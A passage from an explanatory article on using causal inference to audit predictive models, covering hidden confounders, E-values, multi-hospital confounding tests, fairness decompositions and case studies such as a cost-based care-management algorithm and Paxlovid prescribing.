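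A predictor trained on these records will estimate risks of 8% and 10% in either case. Someone who reads a transparent model perfectly will learn those two numbers but nothing about exercise. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) points out that the usual statistical principles still apply to an estimate that isn't causal. A larger sample would therefore narrow the confidence interval around the risk ratio of 0.80 (8% divided by 10%) without showing whether the supplement saves anyone. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the general rule that data cannot validate the assumption that no confounder is missing.

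### What extra information can separate them?

A randomised trial would distinguish the two models most directly. If a coin toss decides who takes the supplement, exercise will be about equally common in both groups. The risk would then be about 8% with the supplement and 10% without it if the supplement works, and about 9% in both groups if it doesn't.

*When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a statistical test for hidden confounders that compares the effect estimated from records with the effect found in an existing trial. If the records include every confounder, the two effects should match among people with the same features. The test assumes that the treatment works equally well for such people in both datasets, which is doubtful when a trial admits only unusual patients. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 94% of adults with asthma would have been ineligible for the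 trials used to define asthma treatment.

Negative controls don't need a trial. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected hidden cause can. Sports injuries would work here, since exercise can cause them and a vitamin pill is unlikely to. Suppose that 4% of people who exercise have a sports injury each year, compared with 1% of the others. The rate would then be 3.1% among people who take the supplement and 2.5% among those who don't. This difference would suggest that the two groups differ in how much they exercise.

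A negative control exposure is a variable that cannot affect the outcome but is influenced by the same hidden cause. Owning a tracksuit doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, so if tracksuit owners die of it less often, something else about them must be responsible. *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis* (2026) says negative controls can detect confounding and, with additional assumptions, help correct for it. A negative control that shows no association is reassuring only if the hidden cause influences it.

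Researchers can also compare several hospitals or periods. If the supplement has the same direct effect everywhere, its risk ratio should be about 0.80 at every hospital with similar patients. If exercise is responsible, the ratio will be 1 at a hospital where people who exercise are no more likely than others to take the supplement. But outcomes also differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to confounding, such as the quality of nursing, and researchers who make only a simple comparison could mistake these differences for signs of a hidden confounder.

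### A test across many hospitals

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) presents a test that allows such differences. It assumes instead that how hospitals choose treatments varies independently of how their patients' outcomes arise. Knowing that a hospital gives unusually high doses of a drug should not help predict how its patients would fare at any particular dose.

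A hidden confounder can make the two look related. Suppose that doctors give sicker patients more of a drug that has no effect, and nobody records how sick the patients were:

dose = hospital's usual dose + severity + random variation

days in hospital = 10 + 2 × severity

Severity and the random variation both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread. On average, half of the gap between a patient's dose and the usual dose is then due to severity, which gives:

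expected days in hospital = 10 + dose − usual dose

| Hospital | Usual dose | Expected days, as a model would learn them | Expected days at a dose of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 + dose | 13 |
| B | 2 | 8 + dose | 12 |
| C | 3 | 7 + dose | 11 |

Within each hospital, the drug seems to lengthen a patient's stay by a day per unit. Records from only one hospital would give no reason to doubt this. But the line relating length of stay to dose starts lower at hospitals where the usual dose is higher. A patient who gets 4 units at hospital A is probably very ill, because that is far above the usual dose there, while a patient who gets the same dose at hospital C is probably less ill.

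The test looks for this kind of link:

1. For each hospital, the researcher fits one model that predicts the treatment from the recorded features and another that predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment.
2. The researcher calculates the covariance, across hospitals, between each coefficient of the treatment model and each coefficient of the outcome model. Unrelated coefficients have a covariance of zero.
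3. The test statistic is T = √(sum of the squared covariances). In the example, the usual dose and the starting point have a covariance of −2/3 and the slope never changes, so T is 0.67.
4. To find out how large T could be by chance, the researcher resamples the patients 1,000 times, refits the models and shuffles the treatment coefficients among the hospitals, which breaks any link between the two sets.
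5. If the original T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the test rejects the hypothesis that the coefficients are independent.

Karlsson and Krijthe proved that, in a linear model with a normally distributed hidden confounder, such a link can arise only if the treatment policy or the confounder's distribution varies between hospitals. If all three hospitals in the table had the same usual dose, the rows would be identical and there would be no link to detect.

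The test improves on an earlier one from *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022), which uses pairs of patients from the same hospital. The earlier test checks whether one patient's treatment helps to predict the other's outcome, after accounting for the other patient's own treatment and both patients' features. In the dose example the treatment would help, because a high dose for one patient suggests that the hospital tends to give high doses, which makes the other patient's dose a weaker sign of illness. The earlier test is less likely to detect a confounder when there are many features to account for. One version also gave false alarms in 28% of later simulations, against a target of 5%.

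### How well does the test work?

In one set of simulations, the researchers created 100 hospitals with 100 patients each and let average outcomes differ between hospitals for harmless reasons. The table shows how often each method reported a problem.

| Method | True relationships | No hidden confounder | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test with straight lines | Straight | 5% | 100% |
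| New test with curves | Curved | 4% | 100% |
| New test with straight lines | Curved | 65% | 53% |
| Test on pairs of patients, linear version | Straight | 4% | 100% |
| Test on pairs of patients, flexible version | Curved | 11% | 35% |
| Simple comparison of hospitals, linear version | Straight | 81% | 86% |

The new test was almost perfect when its models had the right form. When the researchers fitted straight lines to curved relationships, the test reported a hidden confounder more often in data without one than in data with one. More flexible models avoid these false alarms, but they make a real confounder harder to detect unless each hospital has more patients.

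Adding hospitals improved detection faster than adding patients to each hospital. With only a few hospitals, the simple comparison worked best, but its stronger assumption also caused the high rate of false alarms shown in the table.

Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of American twin births from 1989 to 1991, with states in place of hospitals. The parents' ages, the number of prenatal visits and the other features were real, but the researchers generated the treatment and the outcome themselves so they would know the right answer. They made five features into confounders and hid some of them from the tests. The new test detected the missing confounders more often than the other methods, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5% when all five were visible. This shows that the test can work despite realistic differences between places, but not that the independence assumption holds for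 real treatments, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

### What can one conclude from the result?

A rejection means that at least one of the test's assumptions is false. There may be a hidden confounder, or the models may have the wrong form. The hospitals' policies and outcomes may also be linked for a reason unrelated to individual patients. For example, large teaching hospitals might give higher doses and have better nurses. In their earlier paper, Karlsson and Krijthe show that selection can also cause a false alarm if it differs between hospitals. A rejection is therefore a reason to distrust a causal reading of the data, but it does not identify the hidden cause or measure the harm.

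The same paper interprets a non-rejection as evidence that there is no hidden confounder, because linked policies and outcomes can only produce false alarms. This conclusion is too strong for most real data. The flexible version of the older test missed the confounder in 65% of the simulations in the table, even with 100 hospitals. Two differences between hospitals can also cancel out. In the dose example, if average severity varied between hospitals as much as the usual dose did, and independently of it, the covariance would be zero and both tests would miss the confounder.

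A non-rejection is weak evidence against hidden confounding unless the researcher has checked that treatment varies between hospitals among patients with similar features, and has simulated how often the test would detect a confounder large enough to worry about.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Many datasets come from one place, with no trial or negative control to compare them with. Researchers can still do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The analysis provides no evidence that such a confounder exists.

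The best-known version is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced. It comes from a formula in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) for the largest risk ratio that a hidden confounder could produce by itself:

largest risk ratio = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is how many times more common the confounder is in one treatment group than in the other, and b is how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. Both describe what remains after adjusting for the recorded features. The E-value is the answer when a and b are equal. Setting E² / (2E − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving for E gives:

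E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula applies to risk ratios above 1, so the ratio for a protective association has to be inverted first. For the supplement, 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, and the E-value is 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81. A confounder that is 1.81 times as common among people who don't take the supplement, and that multiplies the risk of death by 1.81, could account for the entire association. If one of these links is weaker, the other must be stronger. In the example, lack of exercise is only 1.67 times as common among people who don't take the supplement (50% compared with 30%), but it triples the risk. It could therefore produce a risk ratio of up to 1.36, more than the 1.25 required.

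VanderWeele and Ding give a real example with the same risk ratio, in which breastfed children had a lower risk of leukaemia (risk ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). The E-value for the end of the interval closest to no effect is 1.4, and they thought a confounder that strong was plausible. They found the evidence much stronger for deaths from respiratory infection, where babies fed only formula had 3.9 times the risk of babies fed only breast milk. The E-values were 7.2 for that estimate and 3.0 for the same end of its interval.

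Researchers can report E-values alongside a model that people can read. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) does this for a decision tree that divides American counties by how strongly an airborne pollutant is associated with deaths. Across all counties, raising the pollutant from 5 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre was associated with 8.9% more deaths. The E-value was 1.40, which means that a modest unrecorded confounder could explain the association.

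### Criticisms of the E-value

Some statisticians object that the E-value rests on a hidden assumption about how common the confounder is. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, urge researchers to pay attention to this assumption, and *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) describes it as a prevalence of 100% among the exposed. VanderWeele and Ding, however, consider it a strength that the method doesn't require researchers to specify a prevalence.

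The formula's limit holds however common the confounder is, but a confounder can reach that limit only if everyone in the higher-risk group has it. In the supplement example, a confounder with two links of 1.81 would have to affect everyone who doesn't take the supplement and 55% of those who do to reach the limit. If it affected 50% and 28% instead, the links would be equally strong, but the risk ratio would be only 1.15. The E-value can therefore make a finding look more fragile than it is.

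An E-value can also make a finding look too secure. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) warns that when several confounders are missing, their combined effect may be so large that even a high E-value is little evidence of causation. The E-value is also calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it cannot show which confounders exist. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the finding is plausible.

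Researchers don't always make that judgment carefully. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. VanderWeele and Mathur add that 33 of the 87 gave E-values for the estimate but not for the confidence interval, and that only 34 named a specific confounder that might be missing. They suspect that researchers tend to report E-values when the values are reassuring. But they point out that of 69 comparison papers without E-values from the same journals, 52 did not discuss hidden confounding at all.

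In *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*, Poole (2020) asks how often an association that scientists took seriously has turned out to come entirely from confounders nobody had suspected. If this is rare, researchers would do better to investigate the confounders they can name.

*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) describes a method that is more informative but takes more work. The researcher recalculates the effect for a range of assumed confounder strengths, or assigns a probability to each strength. Readers can see how the estimate changes and disagree with particular assumptions.

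### When the missing factor is a treatment

An E-value can be high for a relationship that would be dangerous to act on. Suppose the feature is asthma and the missing factor is intensive care, which lowers the risk of death from 15% to 5%. If 70% of asthmatic patients and 50% of other patients receive intensive care, their observed risks of death are 8% and 10%, the same as in the supplement example.

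Because intensive care is a mediator, asthma does affect survival in this case, and there may be no confounder to find. A high E-value would correctly suggest that the association is causal, but sending asthmatic patients home would be no safer. The tests across hospitals don't help either, because they don't detect a hidden mediator. Karlsson and Krijthe showed this in their earlier paper by checking every possible arrangement of arrows between a treatment, an outcome and one hidden variable.

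The useful quantity is the untreated risk. If care reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, and hospitals choose patients for it at random within each group, then:

untreated risk = observed risk / (1 − share treated × proportional reduction in risk)

Going from 15% to 5% is a reduction of two-thirds. For patients without asthma, the untreated risk is 10% / (1 − 0.5 × 2/3) = 15%. For asthmatic patients, the answer depends on how many of them received the care:

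| Share of asthmatic patients treated | Their untreated risk | Compared with 15% for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | Lower |
| 70% | 15% | The same |
| 90% | 20% | Higher |

This is also a sensitivity analysis, but it varies the treatment rather than a confounder. An auditor could take the proportional reduction from a trial and the shares from hospital statistics, even if nobody recorded which patients received the care.

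The calculation will be wrong if doctors chose the sickest patients, as they usually do for intensive care. Severity then influences both the care and the outcome, and recording the care would not remove this confounding. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) cites separate bounds that Ding and VanderWeele derived for a hidden common cause of a mediator and an outcome.

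### Testing one suspicious feature

To use these methods on a predictor, an auditor can take the suspicious input as the treatment and the model's other inputs as the recorded features. VanderWeele and Ding don't ask for E-values in studies that only predict. E-values become relevant when someone wants to know whether the suspicious input itself changes the outcome.

The auditor should first sort the possible hidden causes by whether they come before or after the feature. In the pneumonia data, good access to doctors could make a diagnosis of asthma more likely and also improve survival, so it would be a confounder. Seeking help early because of asthma would be a mediator, as would intensive care. The auditor should also sort the model's other inputs this way, because an input that may be a consequence of asthma, such as blood oxygen, can hide part of asthma's effect. The auditor may need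 to refit the model without that input before calculating anything.

The auditor can then calculate an E-value for the confounders. VanderWeele and Ding allow an odds ratio to replace a risk ratio when fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome, so the 20% lower odds of death for asthma give an E-value of about 1.81. To explain the pattern by itself, access to doctors would need to be linked to both asthma and survival roughly that strongly.

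In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) similarly analyzed 2,469 intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment, the death rate at any given time was 35% lower with stable asthma (a hazard ratio of 0.65), and the E-value was 2.03. They concluded that the finding was robust and suggested that the biology of asthma might protect against sepsis.

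The evidence is weaker than that, because the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.44 to 0.97. The same formula gives an E-value of only 1.17 for the upper end, so a weak confounder could make the result compatible with no effect. E-values also don't account for selection bias, as VanderWeele and Ding point out. Every patient in the study was already in intensive care, so doctors' admission decisions could have made asthma seem protective, as they could have in the pneumonia data.

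The test across hospitals would be hard to apply to the pneumonia data. The 78 hospitals had an average of 182 patients and 20 deaths each, far too few to fit a reliable model with 46 features at every hospital. It might be simpler and more useful to check whether asthma looked most protective at the hospitals that sent the largest share of asthmatic patients to intensive care. If it did, treatment would be a more plausible explanation. This check requires one figure per hospital and no new patient-level data, although those hospitals might also differ in other ways.

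A negative control could help test whether staff took shorter histories from patients who were close to death. If they did, other facts from a patient's past would also be missing more often for those who died. For example, having an appendix removed years ago should not protect anyone from pneumonia. If it seemed to in these records, incomplete histories would be a likely reason, and they might also explain the asthma pattern.

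## How can an unfair prediction be traced to a hidden cause?

A model's predictions can also be suspicious because they differ between groups of people, such as when the model predicts a lower chance of success for members of one religion than for members of another. Either discrimination or a hidden confounder can produce such a gap, and the size of the gap is not enough to tell them apart.

### Splitting a gap into three parts

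Researchers often divide a gap between groups into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through other variables that membership influences, and a spurious effect from common causes of membership and the outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) attributes this method to Zhang and Bareinboim, who derived a formula in which the three parts account for the whole gap.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe a causal model of work visas in which a person's country influences both their religion and their chance of a visa. Suppose that a model predicts whether applicants will succeed:

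predicted chance = 50% + 20 points for a skilled job + 20 points for a favoured country − 5 points for the minority religion

Suppose employers discriminate, so that 40% of minority applicants have skilled jobs, compared with 60% of majority applicants. Suppose also that only 30% of minority applicants come from a favoured country, compared with 70% of majority applicants, and that country has no effect on jobs. If the model starts at 50%, adds 20 points for a skilled job and 20 for a favoured country, and subtracts 5 for minority applicants, its average prediction is 50 + 12 + 14 = 76% for the majority and 50 + 8 + 6 − 5 = 59% for the minority.

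| Applicants | Average prediction | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants as they are | 59% | |
| The same people, if the model did not penalise their religion | 64% | Direct effect: 5 points |
| The same people, if they also had the jobs they would have had in the majority religion | 68% | Indirect effect: 4 points |
| Majority applicants as they are | 76% | Spurious effect: 8 points |

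Anyone who can read this model will see the 5-point penalty. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that nobody can confirm that a model has no direct effect without access to its inner workings. But the formula does not show why fewer minority applicants have skilled jobs.

Suppose an auditor has the applicants' predictions, religions and jobs but not their countries. Among applicants with the same kind of job, the gap is 13 points, and the auditor might attribute all of it to the direct effect of religion, which is only 5 points. A hidden confounder can also conceal discrimination. If 70% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants came from favoured countries, minority applicants would score 3 points higher than majority applicants with the same kind of job, despite the 5-point penalty.

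*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that fairness measures based on associations systematically understate harm when permissible features partly mask a direct effect. This happens in the second visa example, but in the first the association overstates the direct effect.

The parts can also offset each other. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small example in which female candidates have a direct disadvantage of 1/6 and a spurious advantage of the same size.

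Sources differ on whether a spurious effect is fair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* says that causal definitions permit this part of a gap, because group membership did not cause it. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, count it as indirect discrimination and want it to be close to zero. In the visa example, the answer might depend on why the government favours certain countries. A trade agreement would be a more acceptable reason than a wish to exclude a religion.

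### When spending stands in for illness

A hidden cause can also distort the outcome that a model learns to predict. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing support and primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm that affected millions of patients. The researchers had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with its inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' health records.

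The researchers found the problem by comparing patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Comparing average scores would not have suggested a disadvantage, because Black patients scored slightly higher on average (52nd percentile, compared with 50th).

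Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted patients' medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Unequal access to care had lowered spending on them, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Access to care was a mediator between race and spending, as intensive care may have been in the asthma case.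 Here, though, patients looked healthier than they were because they lacked care.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare make it harder for poorer patients to get care, even when they have insurance. Doctors' attitudes and patients' trust may also matter. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much each factor reduced spending.

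It did test whether changing the outcome would change who was selected. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
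| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors had corrected little of the problem when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

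The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and costs, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was a test result and not a measured benefit to patients, since the paper describes using such improvements in a later version of the algorithm only as a plan.

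The paper does not name the manufacturer, but Roche's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* reported that the health services company Optum used the algorithm. The case has become a standard example in medical AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cites it alongside evidence that chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black, Hispanic and poorer patients.

### Unequal accuracy in cancer diagnosis

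Finding the cause is harder when the inputs are images. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a December 2025 study led by Harvard Medical School. The researchers tested four models that diagnose cancer from microscope slides, using samples of 20 cancer types. In about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, accuracy differed between groups defined by race, gender or age. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

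The researchers proposed three causes. One was that some groups had contributed fewer slides to the training data. But gaps sometimes remained when groups had contributed similar numbers, perhaps because some cancers are more common in certain groups and the models had become better at diagnosing them in those groups. The models may also have used mutations as a proxy for cancer type, which would work less well in groups where those mutations are rarer. Dawood and colleagues found a similar problem, in which models predicted one biomarker by detecting another.

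The team then retrained the models with a method called FAIR-Path, which teaches a model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. This reduced the gaps by about 88%. Another review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than a typical one. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes an earlier study in which standard corrections, such as giving more weight to under-represented groups, helped only slightly.

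FAIR-Path's success suggests that the models had been using signals related to demographic groups. This evidence is not conclusive, because the method also strengthened the distinction between cancer types, which could have improved accuracy for other reasons. The result also does not show how much each of the three causes contributed. To learn whether it should collect more slides from a particular group, a hospital would need to vary the number of slides while keeping the mix of cancers and mutations the same.

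### Counterfactual fairness

Some researchers build causal assumptions into the definition of fairness. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ if A were a′ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the group, a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and X is the person's other features. Changing the group also changes every feature that the group influences. Developers can satisfy the definition by using only information that group membership does not affect. In practice, they often estimate how membership affects each feature and train the model on what remains after removing that effect.

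This can fail if there is a hidden confounder. Suppose that visa applicants from the minority religion average 60 on a language test and those from the majority average 70. A developer assumes that religion caused the difference and gives the model only each applicant's distance from the average for their religion. A minority applicant who scores 60 gets a value of 0. But suppose that country, not religion, caused the difference. If she had belonged to the majority religion, she would still have come from the same country and scored 60, which would have given her a value of −10. Her prediction would have changed, so the model is not counterfactually fair.

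Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to calculate how unfair such a model could be. One of their examples predicts American law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, with race as the protected attribute. An unrecorded factor, such as private tutoring, might have raised both the earlier grades and the test scores. Their method has four steps:

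1. They fit a causal model that assumes no hidden confounding, and train a predictor on the parts of the grades and test scores that this model leaves unexplained.
2. They fit a second causal model to the same records, this time assuming that the unexplained parts have a correlation of p.
3. They use the second model to calculate what each student's grades and test score would have been if the student had been of another race.
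4. They run the predictor on the real and the hypothetical student, and average the squared differences between the two predictions.

They then repeat this for different values of p. As in other sensitivity analyses, experts have to judge which values are plausible. With more than two features, an algorithm limits the size of the correlations and searches for the combination that makes the predictor most unfair.

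For the law students, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then increased again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect the first jump came from a small error in the form of the model and the final increase from numerical instability. Results were similar when the model used survey data from British health service staff to predict employees' health from their satisfaction at work.

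In both datasets, the predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary models, one that used race and one that did not. However, the researchers did not test the ordinary models the same way. They measured how far those models' predictions were from the fair predictor's, and predictions can differ for reasons unrelated to race. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the method protects people under hidden confounding.

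### Bounds on unfair effects

Schröder and colleagues point out that Kilbertus and colleagues consider only hidden confounding between features. Their own method also covers hidden causes, like country in the language test example, that affect both group membership and another variable. That other variable can be the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder.

One method separates each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects into a part that the data determine and a part that depends on the hidden confounder. A number Γ limits how much the confounder's distribution within a group may differ from what it would be if someone had assigned people to that group. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and for larger values the method calculates the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. A confounder within the assumed limit could account for the whole of a direct effect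 if the bounds include zero, as they do when they run from −0.02 to 0.14, but not if they run from 0.06 to 0.14.

The same bounds can guide training. The developer chooses a maximum size for each effect, and the training algorithm looks for accurate predictions while penalising the model if its worst-case effect exceeds that maximum. Schröder and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a hidden confounder of group membership and the outcome. The table gives the average bounds over five runs:

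| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fairness requirement that ignores hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fairness requirement on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

The requirement that did not account for hidden confounding removed most of the indirect effect but left a direct effect of about 0.05. The worst-case requirement nearly eliminated both effects. These guarantees hold only if Γ is large enough and the rest of the causal diagram is correct.

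The researchers also used a survey of American inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case method predicted similar lengths. The researchers attribute the original gap to historical bias, which is plausible, but the worst-case method would have narrowed the gap whatever its cause. Possible hidden confounders they mention, such as housing and family background, could still have contributed.

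### Who received Paxlovid?

Bounds can also help to audit decisions that people have already made. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, examined who received Paxlovid, a drug for covid-19. If doctors gave it to a smaller share of Black patients than of white patients, this could reflect unequal treatment or an unrecorded difference in how much patients needed it. The researchers therefore wanted to compare the treatment rate among the needy, meaning the share who received the drug among patients who would have died without it:

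treatment rate among the needy = P(treated | would die if untreated)

Nobody can observe this directly, because once a patient has taken the drug, there is no record of what would have happened without it. But deaths from before Paxlovid became available show the untreated risk for patients with given features, and later records show who received the drug. To combine the two periods, Byun and colleagues assume that patients with the same features had the same untreated risk in both, and that the mix of features among needy patients in each racial group did not change. New variants or vaccination could have violated these assumptions if the recorded features did not capture their effects.

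Even without assuming any limit on hidden confounding, such data can sometimes give useful bounds. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived without treatment, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 needy patients, or 44% to 56%. Among covid-19 outpatients, however, death was much rarer than treatment. If 10 of 1,000 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 100, they may have treated all of the needy patients or none of them.

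The researchers therefore introduced a limit, γ, on how much doctors' decisions could reflect unrecorded signs of need. Among patients with the same recorded features, those who would survive untreated can be at most γ times as likely to receive the drug as those who would die, and at least 1/γ times as likely. If r is the untreated risk and t is the share of patients treated, the bounds are:

t / (r + γ × (1 − r)) ≤ treatment rate among the needy ≤ t / (r + (1 − r) / γ)

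For example, suppose that two groups each have an untreated risk of 1%, and that doctors treat 10% of group A and 7% of group B:

| Limit on hidden confounding | Group A | Group B | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (none) | 10% | 7% | No |
| γ = 1.1 | 9.1% to 11.0% | 6.4% to 7.7% | No |
| γ = 1.2 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 5.8% to 8.4% | Yes |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | Yes |

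A hidden confounder with a γ of 1.1 could not explain this gap, but one with a γ of 1.2 could.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to outpatients in a national database with 7.1 million confirmed covid-19 cases. The ranges for Black and white patients did not overlap for γ up to 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients did not overlap for γ up to 1.21. Black patients had the lower rate in both comparisons.

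To judge whether a hidden confounder could be stronger than that, they measured the influence of diabetes, a recorded condition that raises the risk of severe covid-19. They trained a model to predict who would receive Paxlovid, then switched each patient's diabetes status and compared the two predictions. The predicted chance of treatment never changed by a factor of more than 1.09, so a hidden confounder with the same influence would be too weak to explain either gap.

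The margin is narrow for Black and white patients, and diabetes was the only benchmark condition. How soon patients sought care after their symptoms began might have influenced treatment more than diabetes did. The comparison is also informal, because γ describes the combined influence of all unrecorded signs of need, and several weak ones could add up. The result is strongest for the gap between Black and Asian patients, but even there it shows only that need is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It does not identify the other causes, which could include doctors' decisions, distance from a pharmacy and lack of information.

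### Can race be a cause?

When the groups are racial, counterfactual fairness and the three-part division both require an answer to the question of what would have happened if a person had been of another race. Some critics doubt that this question has a clear meaning. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann warned in 2018 of the "dangers of counterfactual causal thinking" about racial discrimination, in an article that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) cite in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*.

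An analyst who imagines a Black patient as white has to decide whether the patient would also have a different neighbourhood, income, family history and experience of doctors. If none of these change, little differs except the patient's racial label, but if they all change, it is hard to say in what sense this is still the same patient. A deeper objection is that such circumstances are part of what race means in a society, so holding them fixed to isolate a direct effect removes part of what the analysis was supposed to measure. A trial cannot resolve these problems, because nobody can assign race at random.

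One reply is to study perceived race, which researchers can change. Kusner and Loftus suggest showing health professionals two online patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to test as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The résumé tests of language models have the same limitation.

Researchers can also study a cause other than race. The trial of preventive care randomly assigned doctors, and Obermeyer and colleagues changed the outcome that a model predicted. Neither study required imagining a patient of another race. Byun and colleagues used race only to define the groups whose treatment they compared.

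Defenders of causal diagrams say that drawing one forces people to state their assumptions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* argues that causal language can make value judgments more explicit. For example, someone who draws an arrow from race to neighbourhood to a loan decision has to say whether that path is fair. Kusner and Loftus accept that the approach has limits. They take a diagram in which ethnic origin influences nearly everything as a warning that an algorithmic solution would "paper over" a system that needs fundamental change.

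These replies are more convincing for narrow questions than for counterfactual fairness, which still requires an alternative life history for each person. An auditor can often avoid the dispute by asking about a factor that someone could change. For the care-management algorithm, the auditor could ask what a Black patient's score would have been if she had received as much care as white patients with the same illnesses. Answering this still requires causal evidence, but nobody has to decide what it would mean for her to be white.

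## Does removing the offending feature repair the model?

The obvious response to finding a harmful relationship in a model is to remove it. Caruana and colleagues describe five ways to do this for asthma. In their additive model, they could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The neural networks of the 1990s had no separate asthma term, so for these they suggest retraining after dropping asthma from the inputs, removing the asthmatic patients, or relabelling every asthmatic patient in the training data as a death.

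### What each repair assumes

In the earlier example of intensive care, 11% of patients without asthma died, compared with 7.4% of those with asthma. With ordinary hospital care, 20% of the asthmatic patients would have died. If 5% of all patients have asthma, the repairs would have these results:

| Repair | Predicted risk with asthma | What the repair assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | Hospitals will go on treating asthma as before |
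| Set the term to zero | 10.8% | Asthma makes no difference without special care |
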